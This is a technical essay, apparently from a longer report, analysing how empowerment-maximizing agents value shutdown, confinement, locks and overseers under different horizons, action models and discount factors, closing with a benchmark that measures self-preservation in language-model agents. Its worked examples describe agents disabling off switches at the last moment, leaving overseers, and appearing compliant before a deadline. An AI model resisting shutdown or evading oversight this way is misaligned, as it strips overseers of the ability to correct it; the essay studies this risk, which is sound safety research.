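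- **Learned policies** can look many steps ahead without listing sequences. *Scaling Empowered Agents* takes this approach, and notes that an imperfect search for the best set of policies gives a lower bound on empowerment. An agent that uses such estimates may undervalue a state because it has not found the best ways to use it.

Tiomkin and colleagues avoid the growth in sequences by assuming that the agent's actions are weak. The effect of a long series of small pushes is then approximately the sum of their separate effects, and standard methods give the channel capacity for a horizon of any length. They tested this on a simulated pendulum, using a half-second horizon divided into one-millisecond steps. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, but the greedy controller swung it back and forth until it stood upright after about 13 seconds, 26 times its horizon. A short horizon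 can therefore be enough when each small improvement in the score leads toward a much better state.

That condition is less likely to hold for switches and locks. The pendulum's empowerment changes smoothly as it moves, so the controller can follow the slope. Pressing an off switch or closing a lock changes empowerment abruptly, and a method that adds up the effects of small pushes is poorly suited to that. If nothing in the surroundings changes the agent's score before the shutdown comes within its horizon, the agent has no slope to follow, and only a longer horizon would give it a reason to act sooner.

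## How the action model changes the valuation

An empowerment calculation depends on its horizon, which is the number of steps it covers, and on its action model. The action model specifies which action sequences the agent is assumed to have available, whether it can react to what it senses along the way, and what it expects other agents to do. Under a different action model, a lock or shutdown that counted as a large loss of empowerment can count as no loss, even though nothing in the world has changed.

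### Habits and locks

Channel capacity is a maximum over everything the agent could do. Salge and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the controller is free to act, unconstrained by any behaviour strategy. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, calls empowerment a "policy-independent quantity" for this reason. The only limits that count are those of the agent's body and of the information its controller can get.

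Training an agent to obey therefore doesn't reduce its empowerment, but a physical lock does. Suppose an agent has 16 actions, each with a different outcome, and its developers want it to avoid four of them. They can train it never to use those four, or they can disconnect them. In this example, each agent picks at random among the actions it uses.

| Agent | Empowerment | Information its behaviour transmits |
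|---|---|---|
| Uses all 16 actions | 4.00 bits | 4.00 bits |
| Trained to avoid four actions | 4.00 bits | 3.58 bits |
| Trained to repeat one action | 4.00 bits | 0 bits |
| Four actions disconnected | 3.58 bits | 3.58 bits |

The second and fourth agents behave identically, but only the fourth has lost empowerment. Someone who wants the measure to reflect an agent's habits can use the right-hand column instead. Abel and colleagues define empowerment relative to a set of policies, and if that set contains only the agent's own policy, empowerment is the amount of information its behaviour transmits. By that measure, an agent that always repeats one action scores the same as one that is off.

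A greedy empowerment maximizer would thus choose training over disconnection, and would be indifferent between training and being left alone. This holds even for training that leads to its own shutdown. Suppose engineers offer to retrain the agent on the open grid so that ten steps later it walks onto an off tile. Right after the retraining, the agent could still go anywhere, so its five-step score is 5.93 bits and it has no reason to refuse. A longer horizon would not give it one, because the score would still measure what the agent could do rather than what the new habit will make it do. An agent that added up the scores of the states it would actually visit would score this retraining below being left alone.

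Whether something is a habit or a lock depends on how the modeller separates the controller from the body. A program that discards four commands before they reach the motors is a habit if it is part of the controller and a lock if it is part of the body. Abel and colleagues' definition also leaves this choice open, since the set of policies can reflect the shape of a robot or a limited computing budget.

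### The agent that would have stayed anyway

Locking the door lowers an agent's empowerment even if the agent never goes out. In the 5 by 5 room with a gap in its east wall, an agent at the centre with a ten-step horizon scores 6.77 bits. If training has made it stay inside, closing the gap still lowers its score to 4.64 bits, although its movements don't change.

That agent does nothing about its loss because habit controls its actions. A greedy maximizer's objective can also favor staying in the room, but the door still matters to it. In this example, the room has four lamps that the agent can see from anywhere but can switch only from inside, one per step. The table shows how many combinations of final position and lamp pattern the agent can reach in ten steps.

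| Agent's position | Outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the room | 1,104 | 10.11 bits |
| One step closer to the gap | 1,408 | 10.46 bits |
| Inside, right in front of the gap | 1,776 | 10.79 bits |
| Just outside | 1,474 | 10.53 bits |

The agent walks up to the gap but never goes through it, because outside it would have to use steps to get back to the lamps. If someone closes the gap, the agent can reach only 400 outcomes and its score drops to 8.64 bits. It would wedge the door open beforehand if it could, for the same reason that the agent at the cliff edge stays near a drop it will never jump from.

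### Reacting on the way

All the scores so far are open-loop, meaning every action sequence is fixed in advance. Closed-loop empowerment also counts plans such as "wait for the signal, then go left if it is green". Most published calculations are open-loop, which Salge and colleagues say makes them much simpler because each sequence can be treated as a single action with no inner structure. They guessed that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios.

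The guess is right for the grid examples, because an agent that exactly models a deterministic world can predict every reading along the way and learns nothing by looking. Feedback matters when something unpredictable happens midway and changes what the later actions do. Capdepuy's one-step illustration works like the earlier lamp with two switches. If someone else presses the other switch at random, the agent has 0 bits of influence over the lamp when it can't see that switch before acting, and 1 bit when it can.

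Ordinary mutual information is the wrong measure once the agent reacts. Its actions then carry information that it picked up from the world, so part of the match between actions and readings comes from the world's influence on the agent. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only the influence that runs from actions to readings. For two actions A₁ and A₂, a reading S₁ between them and a final reading S₂, Capdepuy writes it as

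I(A₁, A₂ → S₂) = I(A₁; S₂) + I(A₂; S₂ | S₁, A₁).

The second term measures what the second action adds when the agent knows its first action and the reading that followed. Each further action adds another such term. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all ways of choosing actions, including those that depend on earlier readings. Without feedback, directed information equals mutual information, so the open-loop score is a special case.

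Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy with showing in an example that feedback increases empowerment. According to Capdepuy's thesis, feedback can raise a channel's capacity only if the channel has memory, meaning that earlier events affect later ones.

An overseer's signal is such an event. Suppose an agent waits one step while an overseer tosses a coin and shows a red or a green light. The agent then takes one of 16 actions. The first eight trigger a stop if the light is red, and the other eight do if it is green. The agent's final reading is either the outcome of its action or a "stopped" signal.

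- **Open-loop**, every action has a 50% chance of ending in a stop, whatever the agent picks. This is an erasure channel, with a capacity of 0.5 × 4 = 2 bits.
- **Closed-loop**, the agent sees the light first. It can bring about any of the eight safe outcomes or get itself stopped on purpose, which makes nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits.

If the overseer made the same decisions but showed no light, both calculations would give 2 bits. The signal is worth 1.17 bits to the closed-loop agent and nothing to the open-loop agent, because the open-loop score doesn't count obeying the signal as an option. The open-loop agent would leave the overseer for a quiet room with six reliable outcomes, or 2.58 bits, while the closed-loop agent would stay.

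The agent's only mistake is in its forecast. A greedy agent chooses again at each step, so even one that uses open-loop scores would see the light come on and could then keep to the safe actions. It leaves because those scores don't account for its ability to respond to the light later.

### Influencing and being influenced

An agent that follows a signal lets the overseer influence its actions, which requires the plasticity described earlier. Abel and colleagues measure plasticity as the directed information from the agent's observations to its actions, maximized over a chosen set of environments. Their version of directed information applies to any two stretches of time, so it can measure how much last week's instructions affect today's behaviour. An open-loop agent has zero plasticity in every environment, as does an agent that always repeats the same action.

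In the example with the lights, suppose the agent always picks at random among the eight safe actions. Over many rounds, it uses all 16 actions equally often, so its choice of action could carry 4 bits. The colour of the light determines one of those bits, and the other 3 are the agent's own influence on the outcome. If the overseer instead showed one of four colours, each marking four actions as safe, the light would determine 2 bits and leave the agent 2.

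Abel and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. For any agent and environment, empowerment plus plasticity, measured over the same stretches of time, cannot exceed a bound set by the length of the stretches and the number of possible actions and observations. Either quantity can reach the bound, but only when the other is zero. They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever has no effect and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn something at every step. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the light. The lever's control increases gradually across the rooms in between.

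An empowerment maximizer would go to the room where the light gives it no information. This does not mean that it minds taking orders, because the limit applies to an agent's actual behaviour, while a greedy maximizer's score covers everything it could do, including ignoring the overseer. In the example with the lights, it needs some plasticity to get the higher score, since an agent that could not react would have only 2 bits. The limit also applies only when empowerment and plasticity are measured over the same period. An agent can take instructions in the morning and act on its own in the afternoon, and Abel and colleagues allow for this when they write that agents may alternate between phases of plasticity and empowerment.

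### Options missing from the list

A shortened list of action sequences can leave out an exit, and losing that exit then doesn't lower the agent's calculated empowerment. Impoverished empowerment, which builds long sequences from a few short ones, carries this risk. Salge and colleagues point out that in a deterministic world, this method is as likely to keep two sequences that end in neighbouring cells as two that end far apart. A little noise helps because the method then favours sequences that are easier to tell apart.

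In the 5 by 5 room with the gap, the agent at the centre can reach 13 cells in two steps. Suppose it picks four of these cells at random, keeps a sequence of moves to each, and extends each sequence by two steps. It finds the way out only if it picked one of the two cells directly between the centre and the gap. There is a 46% chance that it picked neither, and then its empowerment estimate is the same whether the gap is open or bricked up. But an exact four-step calculation gives 4.86 bits with the gap open and 4.64 with it bricked up.

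Sampling has the same effect on options that require a precise sequence of actions. If a door opens only with a four-digit code, a sample of 1,000 random codes has about a 10% chance of containing the right one. In the other 90% of cases, the agent does not count opening the door among its options, so it would not object if someone changed the lock.

Learned skills can permanently leave out an option, because training may never have produced it. If a robot can walk and push but not turn a handle, an unlocked door adds nothing to its empowerment estimate. The grid agent had a reason to keep its off button because having it raised the score. But if the estimate covers only the five movements, it stays at 2.32 bits with or without the button, and the agent is indifferent to having it removed. The agent still would not press the button, provided that the greedy rule considers all the real actions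 and only the scoring of later states is limited to the five movements.

### A companion that expected to be shot

The action model also covers other agents. The robot that shut down near people scored positions differently when its model of the human changed. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) shows the effect of assuming goodwill, using a computer-controlled character built to support the player in a dungeon game. The character chose actions by combining the player's empowerment (weighted 0.5), its own influence on what the player sensed (0.3) and its own empowerment (0.2), each over two steps.

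The player could move, wait or shoot, and a shot could kill the companion. To score a position, the companion averaged its own empowerment over all the player's possible next moves, treating them as equally likely. Its empowerment was therefore low in the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues write that, as a result, the companion might "flee" from the player it was supposed to support.

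They then added a trust function, which removes a player's move from the average if the probability that it would cut the companion's empowerment from above zero to zero exceeds a set threshold. Moves that are unlikely to be fatal stay in because they might greatly help the player. Expected empowerment in the line of fire rose, so the companion was more likely to stay there. The evidence consists of maps of scores and descriptions of behaviour, with no count of how often the companion fled. The companion's other two motives also influenced where it went.

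Suppose the companion has 4 bits of empowerment in the line of fire if nobody shoots, and 3.5 bits in a corner out of range. The player has six possible moves, and one of them is the fatal shot.

| Companion's model of the player | Score in the line of fire | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| All six moves equally likely | 3.33 bits | Corner |
| Shoots one time in a hundred | 3.96 bits | Line of fire |
| Trusted never to take the fatal shot | 4.00 bits | Line of fire |

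The second and third models lead to the same choice, but only the second depends on how the player behaves. A companion with the trust function would stand even in front of a player who regularly shot companions. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest that future versions learn the player's actual habits, which would let trust depend on evidence. Salge and Polani see a benefit in the fixed assumption because a robot could concentrate on real threats instead of hedging against malevolent or careless people.

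The trust function would delete the move that makes an overseer with an off switch dangerous to the agent, so the agent would have no reason to keep its distance or disable the switch. But the function deletes only moves that leave the agent with no empowerment. Suppose the agent is on the open grid with a ten-step horizon, near an overseer who has six equally likely moves. Five leave the agent alone, and the sixth either switches it off or locks it in the bare 5 by 5 room.

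| The overseer's sixth move | All moves equally likely | With the trust function |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the agent off | 6.49 bits | 7.79 bits |
| Locks the agent in the room | 7.26 bits | 7.26 bits |

Without trust, the agent prefers an overseer who might lock it up to one who might switch it off. Trust reverses this preference, because the agent no longer believes it will be switched off but still expects to be locked up. Guckelsberger and colleagues propose a refinement that would remove the reversal, in which each of the player's moves becomes more or less likely in proportion to how it changes empowerment. The agent would then also expect its overseer to avoid smaller harms, and so would underestimate the risk of confinement as well.

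### A shutdown missing from the model

The trust function removes shutdown from the agent's model on purpose, but shutdown can also be missing because nobody included it. The agent's estimate of its empowerment is then wrong, and Capdepuy notes that only an outside observer with the true probabilities could calculate the exact value. Suppose the cell to the east of the grid agent is an off tile, but the agent's map shows ordinary floor. True empowerment on that cell is 0 bits, while the agent's five-step estimate is 5.93 bits, the same as everywhere else. The agent therefore picks among its five actions at random and has a one in five chance of stepping onto the tile. If the map instead shows an off tile on ordinary floor, the agent avoids a harmless cell.

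An agent that learns only from its own experience has trouble learning about permanent shutdown, because it has never come back from one. It could learn about shutdown from shorter interruptions, from seeing another robot shut down, or from its designers. Until then it does not resist, but its lack of resistance doesn't predict how it will behave later. Once its model includes the off state, that state's score falls to zero and the agent becomes averse to shutdown without any change to its decision rule.

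Ignorance can also lower the agent's estimate. In one of Capdepuy's examples, an agent in a row of three cells can move left, move right or stay. At either end, it has 1 bit of empowerment if it knows which end it is at, but only 0.58 bits if it doesn't, because it cannot tell what "left" and "right" will do. Learning agents avoid unfamiliar surroundings for the same reason. Such an agent may keep away from the room with the power switch only because it cannot yet predict what happens there, though to an observer this would look like fear of being switched off.

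### Whose action was it?

For comparison, Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied reward-seeking agents rather than empowerment-maximizing ones. They asked which learning methods keep interruptions, which temporarily replace the agent's own choice of actions, from distorting what the agent learns. They found that Q-learning already does this because it is off-policy, meaning it values an action by the best the agent could do next, even if something else happens. Sarsa, an on-policy method, uses the action that actually follows, so frequent interruptions affect its values unless someone modifies it.

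Like the off-policy method, empowerment assumes that the agent is free to do its best from the next step on. But an empowerment maximizer still takes interruptions into account if its model includes them, because they change the probabilities of the sensor readings that follow each action. Maximizing over action choices cannot undo that change. Salge and Polani compare the effect of noise, which makes an agent move back from a cliff edge, with on-policy learning.

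Whether an agent gains by disabling its overseer can depend on what its log records. Suppose an overseer silently replaces a quarter of the agent's commands with doing nothing, and the agent learns its model from a log of actions and outcomes. If the log contains the commands the agent gave, the model includes the interventions, and the agent's score is 2.93 bits instead of 4. Disabling the overseer would gain it 1.07 bits. If the log contains the actions its body carried out, each intervention appears as a step in which the agent did nothing and nothing happened. The model then gives 4 bits, and disabling the overseer gains nothing. However, this second agent's forecasts are wrong nearly a quarter of the time, and if it ever learns to compare its commands with its movements, it will also see a gain of 1.07 bits from disabling the overseer.

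## How discounting changes the valuation

A discount factor γ reduces the weight of an outcome with each step of delay. Classic n-step empowerment has no such factor, so it gives full weight to one sensor reading, n steps ahead, and ignores everything after that. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects that empowerment therefore ignores an agent's discount rate. The paper favors a measure of power based on the best value an agent could obtain.

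Discounting applies when researchers treat empowerment as a reward and add it up over time, or when they draw the time of the sensor reading at random. Both methods change how the agent values delayed or temporary restrictions, but neither makes an immediate, permanent shutdown less bad.

### Adding up empowerment over time

A greedy agent compares only the scores of the next states. An agent that receives empowerment as a reward looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total

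V = E(x₀) + γE(x₁) + γ²E(x₂) + … = Σ γᵗ E(xₜ),

where E(xₜ) is the empowerment of its state at step t. Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, call the usual setting "non-cumulative" and work out a cumulative one. Their main version pays the agent for what it does at each step. The reward is

log₂ [ p(aₜ | xₜ₊₁, xₜ) / π(aₜ | xₜ) ],

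where π(aₜ | xₜ) is the probability with which the policy picks the action, and p is the probability of that action for someone who has seen the states before and after it. If the agent picks evenly among 16 actions with different outcomes, seeing the outcome raises the probability of the right action from 1/16 to 1, and the reward is 4 bits. On average the reward equals the information that the agent's behaviour transmits, so the agent has to vary its actions to collect it. As γ approaches 0, only the current step counts and the method reduces to ordinary one-step empowerment.

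Their test used a grid of two rooms joined by a door. Totals were highest in the middle of each room and in the doorway, and low in corners, at a dead end and at the goal. The goal's total was low because reaching it ended the episode, after which the agent could collect nothing. By contrast, Jung and colleagues' taxi valued the end of an episode because its model continued with a fresh start in the centre.

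*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* constructs a case in which maximizing summed n-step empowerment does not lead the agent to explore places it has never seen. This holds for every proper discount.

### A reading at a random time

The other method leaves the date of the sensor reading open. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) draws the delay K from a geometric distribution. Counting from the next step, this is

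P(K = k) = (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹ for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Discounting works as if the reading had a fixed chance of 1 − γ of occurring at each step until it occurred. The average delay is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Distant futures still count, but their weight decreases the further away they are.

Let s⁺ be the state at that random time. The paper defines effective empowerment as the expected value of

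Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

the discounted sum of the information that each action carries about s⁺. As before, "effective" refers to actual behaviour, in this case a human's, and a robot learns to increase the human's total. The discount factor enters this formula twice, once in the random delay and once in the sum.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, keep the random delay but average over the states an agent visits instead of using the discounted sum. They use this average to measure existing agents, so it does not determine what those agents do.

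Schneider and colleagues add up a state's scores for many horizons, multiplying the term for each longer horizon by one more factor of λ. They stress that λ and γ serve different purposes. When they train an agent with this sum as its reward, λ sets how much distant readings matter in scoring a state, and γ sets how much later states matter to the agent.

### Free, boxed and off

To see how discounting affects the ranking of restrictions, suppose an agent collects 4 bits per step when free, 2 when confined and 0 when shut down. With discount factor γ, a constant reward of r per step adds up to r/(1 − γ).

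| Situation, permanent from now on | Bits per step | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Boxed | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The more patient agent's totals are ten times as large, but for both agents the box halves the total and shutdown reduces it to zero. Both would therefore accept up to a 50% risk of immediate shutdown to stay out of the box.

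The 2 bits in the box are an assumption. On the grid of the earlier examples, confinement lowers the sum of one-step scores by far less than that assumption implies. With Leibfried and colleagues' reward in a world without noise, the total depends on how many different routes the agent can take. In the open, five moves are possible at every step, so each step multiplies the number of routes by 5. In a sealed room of m by m cells, where pushing against a wall is the same as standing still, the long-run factor is 1 + 4 cos(π/(m + 1)). For the 5 by 5 room this is 4.46, so the agent can average log₂ 4.46 = 2.16 bits per step, compared with 2.32 in the open.

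| Situation | Share of bits lost, ten-step empowerment | Share of bits lost, summed one-step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 11 by 11 room | 11% | 2% |
| 5 by 5 room | 40% | 7% |
| 3 by 3 room | 59% | 17% |
| Off | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column is for a discount factor close to 1. With a lower discount factor, an agent that starts in the centre loses even less. The loss is smaller than under ten-step empowerment because the discounted sum depends on how many routes the agent can take, which is enormous even in a small room, rather than on how many places it can reach. If the reward is the one-step capacity of each state, the agent loses nothing in any of these rooms, because it can stand in the centre forever with all five outcomes open to it. Adding up one-step scores over a long period therefore doesn't capture the effect of walls the way a long horizon does.

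### Later and shorter restrictions

The next table shows the share of the free agent's total that each restriction removes, using the same 4, 2 and 0 bits per step.

| Restriction | Loss at γ = 0.9 | Loss at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Off for good, starting now | 100% | 100% |
| Off for good after 20 steps | 12% | 82% |
| Off for the first 20 steps, then free | 88% | 18% |
| Boxed for good, starting now | 50% | 50% |
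| Boxed for good after 20 steps | 6% | 41% |
| Boxed for the first 20 steps, then free | 44% | 9% |

The figures come from γ²⁰, the share of the total that lies beyond step 20. An impatient agent barely reacts to a distant shutdown but treats a 20-step pause almost like destruction, while a patient agent does the reverse. Given a choice between a 20-step pause and a lifetime in the box, an agent with γ = 0.9 would choose the box and one with γ = 0.99 would choose the pause. The preference switches at a γ of about 0.966.

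The n-step agent in the deadline calculation had no reason to act until the shutdown came within its horizon. A discounting agent's reason to act grows gradually as the shutdown approaches. At γ = 0.9, a shutdown 20 steps away removes 12% of the total, one 10 steps away removes 35%, and one 5 steps away removes 59%.

Whether the agent prevents the shutdown depends on what prevention costs. Let the off switch be five steps away. Under Leibfried and colleagues' reward, a determined walk to it earns nothing, because a walk with only one possible route transmits no information. The agent gives up five steps of empowerment and then runs forever, for a total of 4γ⁵/(1 − γ). If it ignores the switch, it collects 4(1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ) before the shutdown. Walking over at once is better when

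γ⁵ + γ²⁰ > 1,

which holds for discount factors above about 0.94. The agent with γ = 0.99 would go, and the one with γ = 0.9 would not.

But the second agent can do better by waiting. If it can leave as late as step 15 and still arrive in time, the five lost steps are also discounted, and the condition becomes γ⁵ > ½, which holds for γ above about 0.87. The agent with γ = 0.9 then has 15 free steps and disables the switch at the last moment. More patient agents also prefer to leave late if waiting adds no risk. Inaction well before a deadline is therefore poor evidence that a discounting agent will accept the shutdown.

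Effective empowerment discounts twice, so a future shutdown lowers the value more. For example, an agent might write one of 16 random symbols on a new line of a notebook at each step, and see the notebook until its sensor goes blank after step 20. A symbol written at the start contributes 4 bits if the randomly timed reading comes before the sensor goes blank and nothing if it comes later, so it loses 12% of its value at γ = 0.9. Later symbols lose more because they have less time before the sensor goes blank. The shutdown reduces the whole discounted sum by 36% at γ = 0.9 and 98% at γ = 0.99, compared with 12% and 82% in the table.

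### The discount factor as a risk of ending

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 behaves like one that does not discount but has a 1% chance of stopping at each step. A designer who chooses γ for this reason has already included a risk of shutdown in the agent's total. If the world model contains the same risk, the agent counts it twice.

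A separate 1% chance of permanent shutdown at each step multiplies the discount factor by 0.99, so the free agent's total becomes 4/(1 − 0.99γ). The total is 36.7 bits at γ = 0.9, a loss of 8%, and 201 bits at γ = 0.99, a loss of half. The more patient agent therefore has much more to gain from disabling whatever causes the risk.

The agent's own actions may determine its risk of shutdown. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies reward-seeking agents whose chance of termination depends on the costs their actions have accumulated, and treats the chance of survival as a discount factor that changes with the state. The same idea applies to the monitored agent from the earlier examples, whose overseer has forbidden four of its 16 actions. Suppose the agent collects 4 bits per step by using all 16 actions, with a 1% risk of permanent shutdown at each step, or 3.58 bits per step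 at no risk by using only the 12 permitted actions.

| Behaviour | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 16 actions | 36.7 bits | 201 bits |
| Keeps to the 12 permitted actions | 35.8 bits | 358 bits |

The agent follows the rule only if it is patient enough, with a discount factor above about 0.92. Patience therefore strengthens both the motive to comply with an overseer and the motive to get rid of one.

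These totals assume that the agent knows the risk. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, comes to estimate a zero probability of death along the path it follows, whatever the true risk. This happens because it has only observed its own survival. It can still expect to die from actions it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

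### Where the zero lies

Shutdown removes 100% of the total in every example because the off state scores 0 and every other state scores more. For reward-seeking agents, whether shutdown scores lowest depends on the range of rewards the designer chooses. The same paper models death as the environment no longer sending the agent anything, and proves that this is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 therefore avoids certain death, but subtracting 1 from every reward it receives turns it into the death-seeking agent mentioned earlier.

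Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's behavior, because every policy loses equally. This no longer holds when the agent can die, because the subtractions stop at death and policies that lead to an earlier death lose less. The paper concludes that the range of rewards determines the strength of an agent's drive for self-preservation.

Because capacity cannot fall below zero, an agent that maximizes capacity alone never prefers to be off, at any discount factor. An agent that is also penalized for running may prefer to be off. In the next table, γ is 0.9 and the agent receives a fixed penalty for each step it is on.

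| Cost per step | Free | Boxed | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 bit | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 bits | −10 | −30 | 0 |

With a penalty of 5 bits, the agent switches itself off wherever it is. With a penalty of 3 bits, it resists shutdown while free but prefers it once permanently confined. Such an agent would still be hard to confine, because it would try any escape, however likely to end in shutdown, before giving up. If the box opens after 20 steps, the agent waits if the discount factor γ is above about 0.966 and switches itself off if γ is lower.

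The paper on death suggests using this effect as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, but concedes that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. The table shows a further difficulty for empowerment maximizers, since any cost low enough to keep a free agent running leaves it with a reason to resist shutdown.

A stream of negative rewards can also arise by accident. Leibfried and colleagues' full objective adds an ordinary task reward to the empowerment reward, and a task that gives a negative reward at every step until it finishes has the same effect as the cost in the table. Estimation error can also make the reward negative. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward that uses a learned model to estimate which action led from one state to the next. On average, this reward equals the information actually transmitted minus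 a penalty for the model's errors. Suppose an agent is in a box where none of its 16 equally likely actions has any effect, so the true value is 0 bits. If a badly trained model gives the action taken a probability of only 1/32, the reward is log₂(1/32) − log₂(1/16) = −1 bit. An off state with a reward of 0 then looks better than staying on, until further training removes the error.

### The maximum occupancy principle

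A rival to empowerment has discounting built in. The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues has an agent seek as much variety as possible in its future actions and states. The value of a state s is the expected total

V(s) = Σ γᵗ [ α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ],

starting from s. The first entropy is the unpredictability of the agent's own next action, the second is the unpredictability of the state that follows, and α and β are weights. A dead agent has a single action, "stay", and a single next state, so both entropies are 0 forever. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the principle contains a survival instinct.

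With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent with five actions collects up to 2.32 bits per step, or a discounted total of up to 23.2 bits at γ = 0.9. Leibfried and colleagues' reward gives the same total in a deterministic world where every available action has its own outcome. The occupancy agent would therefore lose the same 7% in the sealed 5 by 5 room, if walls remove the blocked moves from its available actions.

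Empowerment falls when the results of actions become more random, whereas an occupancy agent with β above 0 gains from randomness. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in their four-room world by making the agent move at random in one room, whatever action it chose. Agents spent more time in the noisy room as β increased. They spent less time there as γ increased, because an agent that looks further ahead avoids a place where it cannot reliably get food.

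A small change to the formula removes the agent's preference for staying alive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discuss a variant that measures entropy relative to choosing evenly among the available actions. The reward per step is H(A | s) − log |A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of available actions. They point out that this variant gives no preference for states with many actions. It also gives no preference for being alive, because the reward is never above 0, and a living agent that chooses evenly gets exactly 0, as does a dead agent with its single action.

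### Is death a state of low entropy?

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that the zero assigned to death is a modelling choice that makes sense only in toy worlds. Physically, death breaks down the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, and the result has more entropy than the living body did, so an agent that simply maximized entropy ought to favour death. Kiefer argues that the agent avoids death in the simulations because the modeller has already divided the world into an agent, with its set of possible actions, and everything else.

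How widely the objection applies depends on β. In the following example, a living agent has five actions with deterministic outcomes, while a dead agent's surroundings switch at random among 16 equally likely states.

| Measure | Alive | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy with β = 0 | 2.32 bits per step | 0 bits per step |
| Occupancy with β = 1 | 2.32 bits per step | 4 bits per step |
| One-step empowerment | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |

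The occupancy agent prefers death once β exceeds 0.58. It does not when β = 0, which Kiefer notes was the default in the published experiments. Those results therefore remain valid, but they do not show that seeking entropy in general keeps an agent alive. This version of the objection does not apply to empowerment, because flickering that the agent does not control adds nothing to capacity. That is true only because the definition of empowerment first separates the agent's actions from its sensors.

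Kiefer similarly concludes that the occupancy principle needs an implicit constraint that keeps the agent in existence, and that this constraint is a form of the controllability that empowerment explicitly requires. On this view, both principles are variations on maximizing entropy under constraints, as is active inference, a theory in which agents act to reach preferred states and reduce their uncertainty.

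Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite this argument and accept that survival enters the occupancy principle through how it treats terminal states. In their experiment with two food sources, discussed earlier in connection with horizons, the occupancy agent (γ = 0.99) visited both sources in 94% of its runs and travelled between them 13.3 times per thousand steps. It wandered widely when well fed and headed for food when its energy was low. The active inference agent and the empowerment agent each settled at a single source.

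The occupancy agent has one advantage in this comparison, since its discount factor lets it look roughly 100 steps ahead and the empowerment agent looks only five. Looking far ahead mattered less in the earlier comparison by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, which used a pole balanced on a moving cart. The empowerment agent kept the pole upright, where its score was highest, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side without letting it fall. This fits their rules, since a greedy empowerment maximizer stays at the best state it finds and an occupancy agent has to keep varying its actions to earn reward. Neither comparison included an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of empowerment, which would be a closer match to the occupancy agent.

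Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also had to set a penalty for death for their active inference agent, which minimizes a discounted sum of penalties. Unless its choices were nearly deterministic, an agent with a death penalty of 0 rated a nearly starved state above a well-fed one and was, in their words, "rewarded for starving". The agent's stated preferences gave death a probability of one in a million, which implies a penalty of 13.8 per step. At γ = 0.99, this gives a total of 13.8/0.01, or about 1,382, while at γ = 0.9 the total would have been 138. With the penalty set to 1,382, the agent lived long but explored little. For the main experiments they chose 100, which produced both survival and exploration.

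## Whether present AI agents rank these restrictions in the same way

An agent that acted as if it were maximizing empowerment would resist permanent shutdown most, confinement less and mere observation not at all. Recent tests of language-model agents, which choose actions and carry them out with software tools, allow a rough comparison with this ranking. Developers do not train these agents to maximize empowerment, and many other objectives also make permanent shutdown worse than restriction, so even a perfect match would not show that the agents maximize empowerment.

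The tests measure how often agents resist, which the greedy rule does not predict directly. A strict maximizer takes any gain, so if resisting had no downside, it would resist both confinement and deletion every time. Its ranking of the two would produce different rates of resistance only if resisting had a downside or a risk, or if the agent chose partly at random and was more likely to resist larger losses.

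### The SurvAIval benchmark

In *SurvAIval*, published in November 2026, a simulated human gives an agent a decision to make about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or pass its work to a replacement. The researchers ran 15 models from six developers through 142 scenarios, which gave 6,944 episodes of at most 20 turns each. They define self-preservation as any behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason.

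A language model judge rates each episode from 0, where the agent promptly does what the human needs, to 3, where it refuses or defeats the outcome. A rating of 1 or more counts as self-preservation. Fixed rules then check the log of tool calls to see whether the needed step happened. If the judge finds self-preservation and the step did not happen, the episode counts as one where the agent blocked the outcome. In 96.1% of episodes, a second judge agreed with the first on whether there was self-preservation.

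Overall, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the needed outcome did not happen.

To find out what drives the behaviour, the researchers defined eight pressures and set all of them high in 46 base scenarios. For 12 of these, they also wrote eight variants, each lowering one pressure. In those 12 scenarios, agents blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when all eight pressures were high. The last column shows how much each variant changed that rate.

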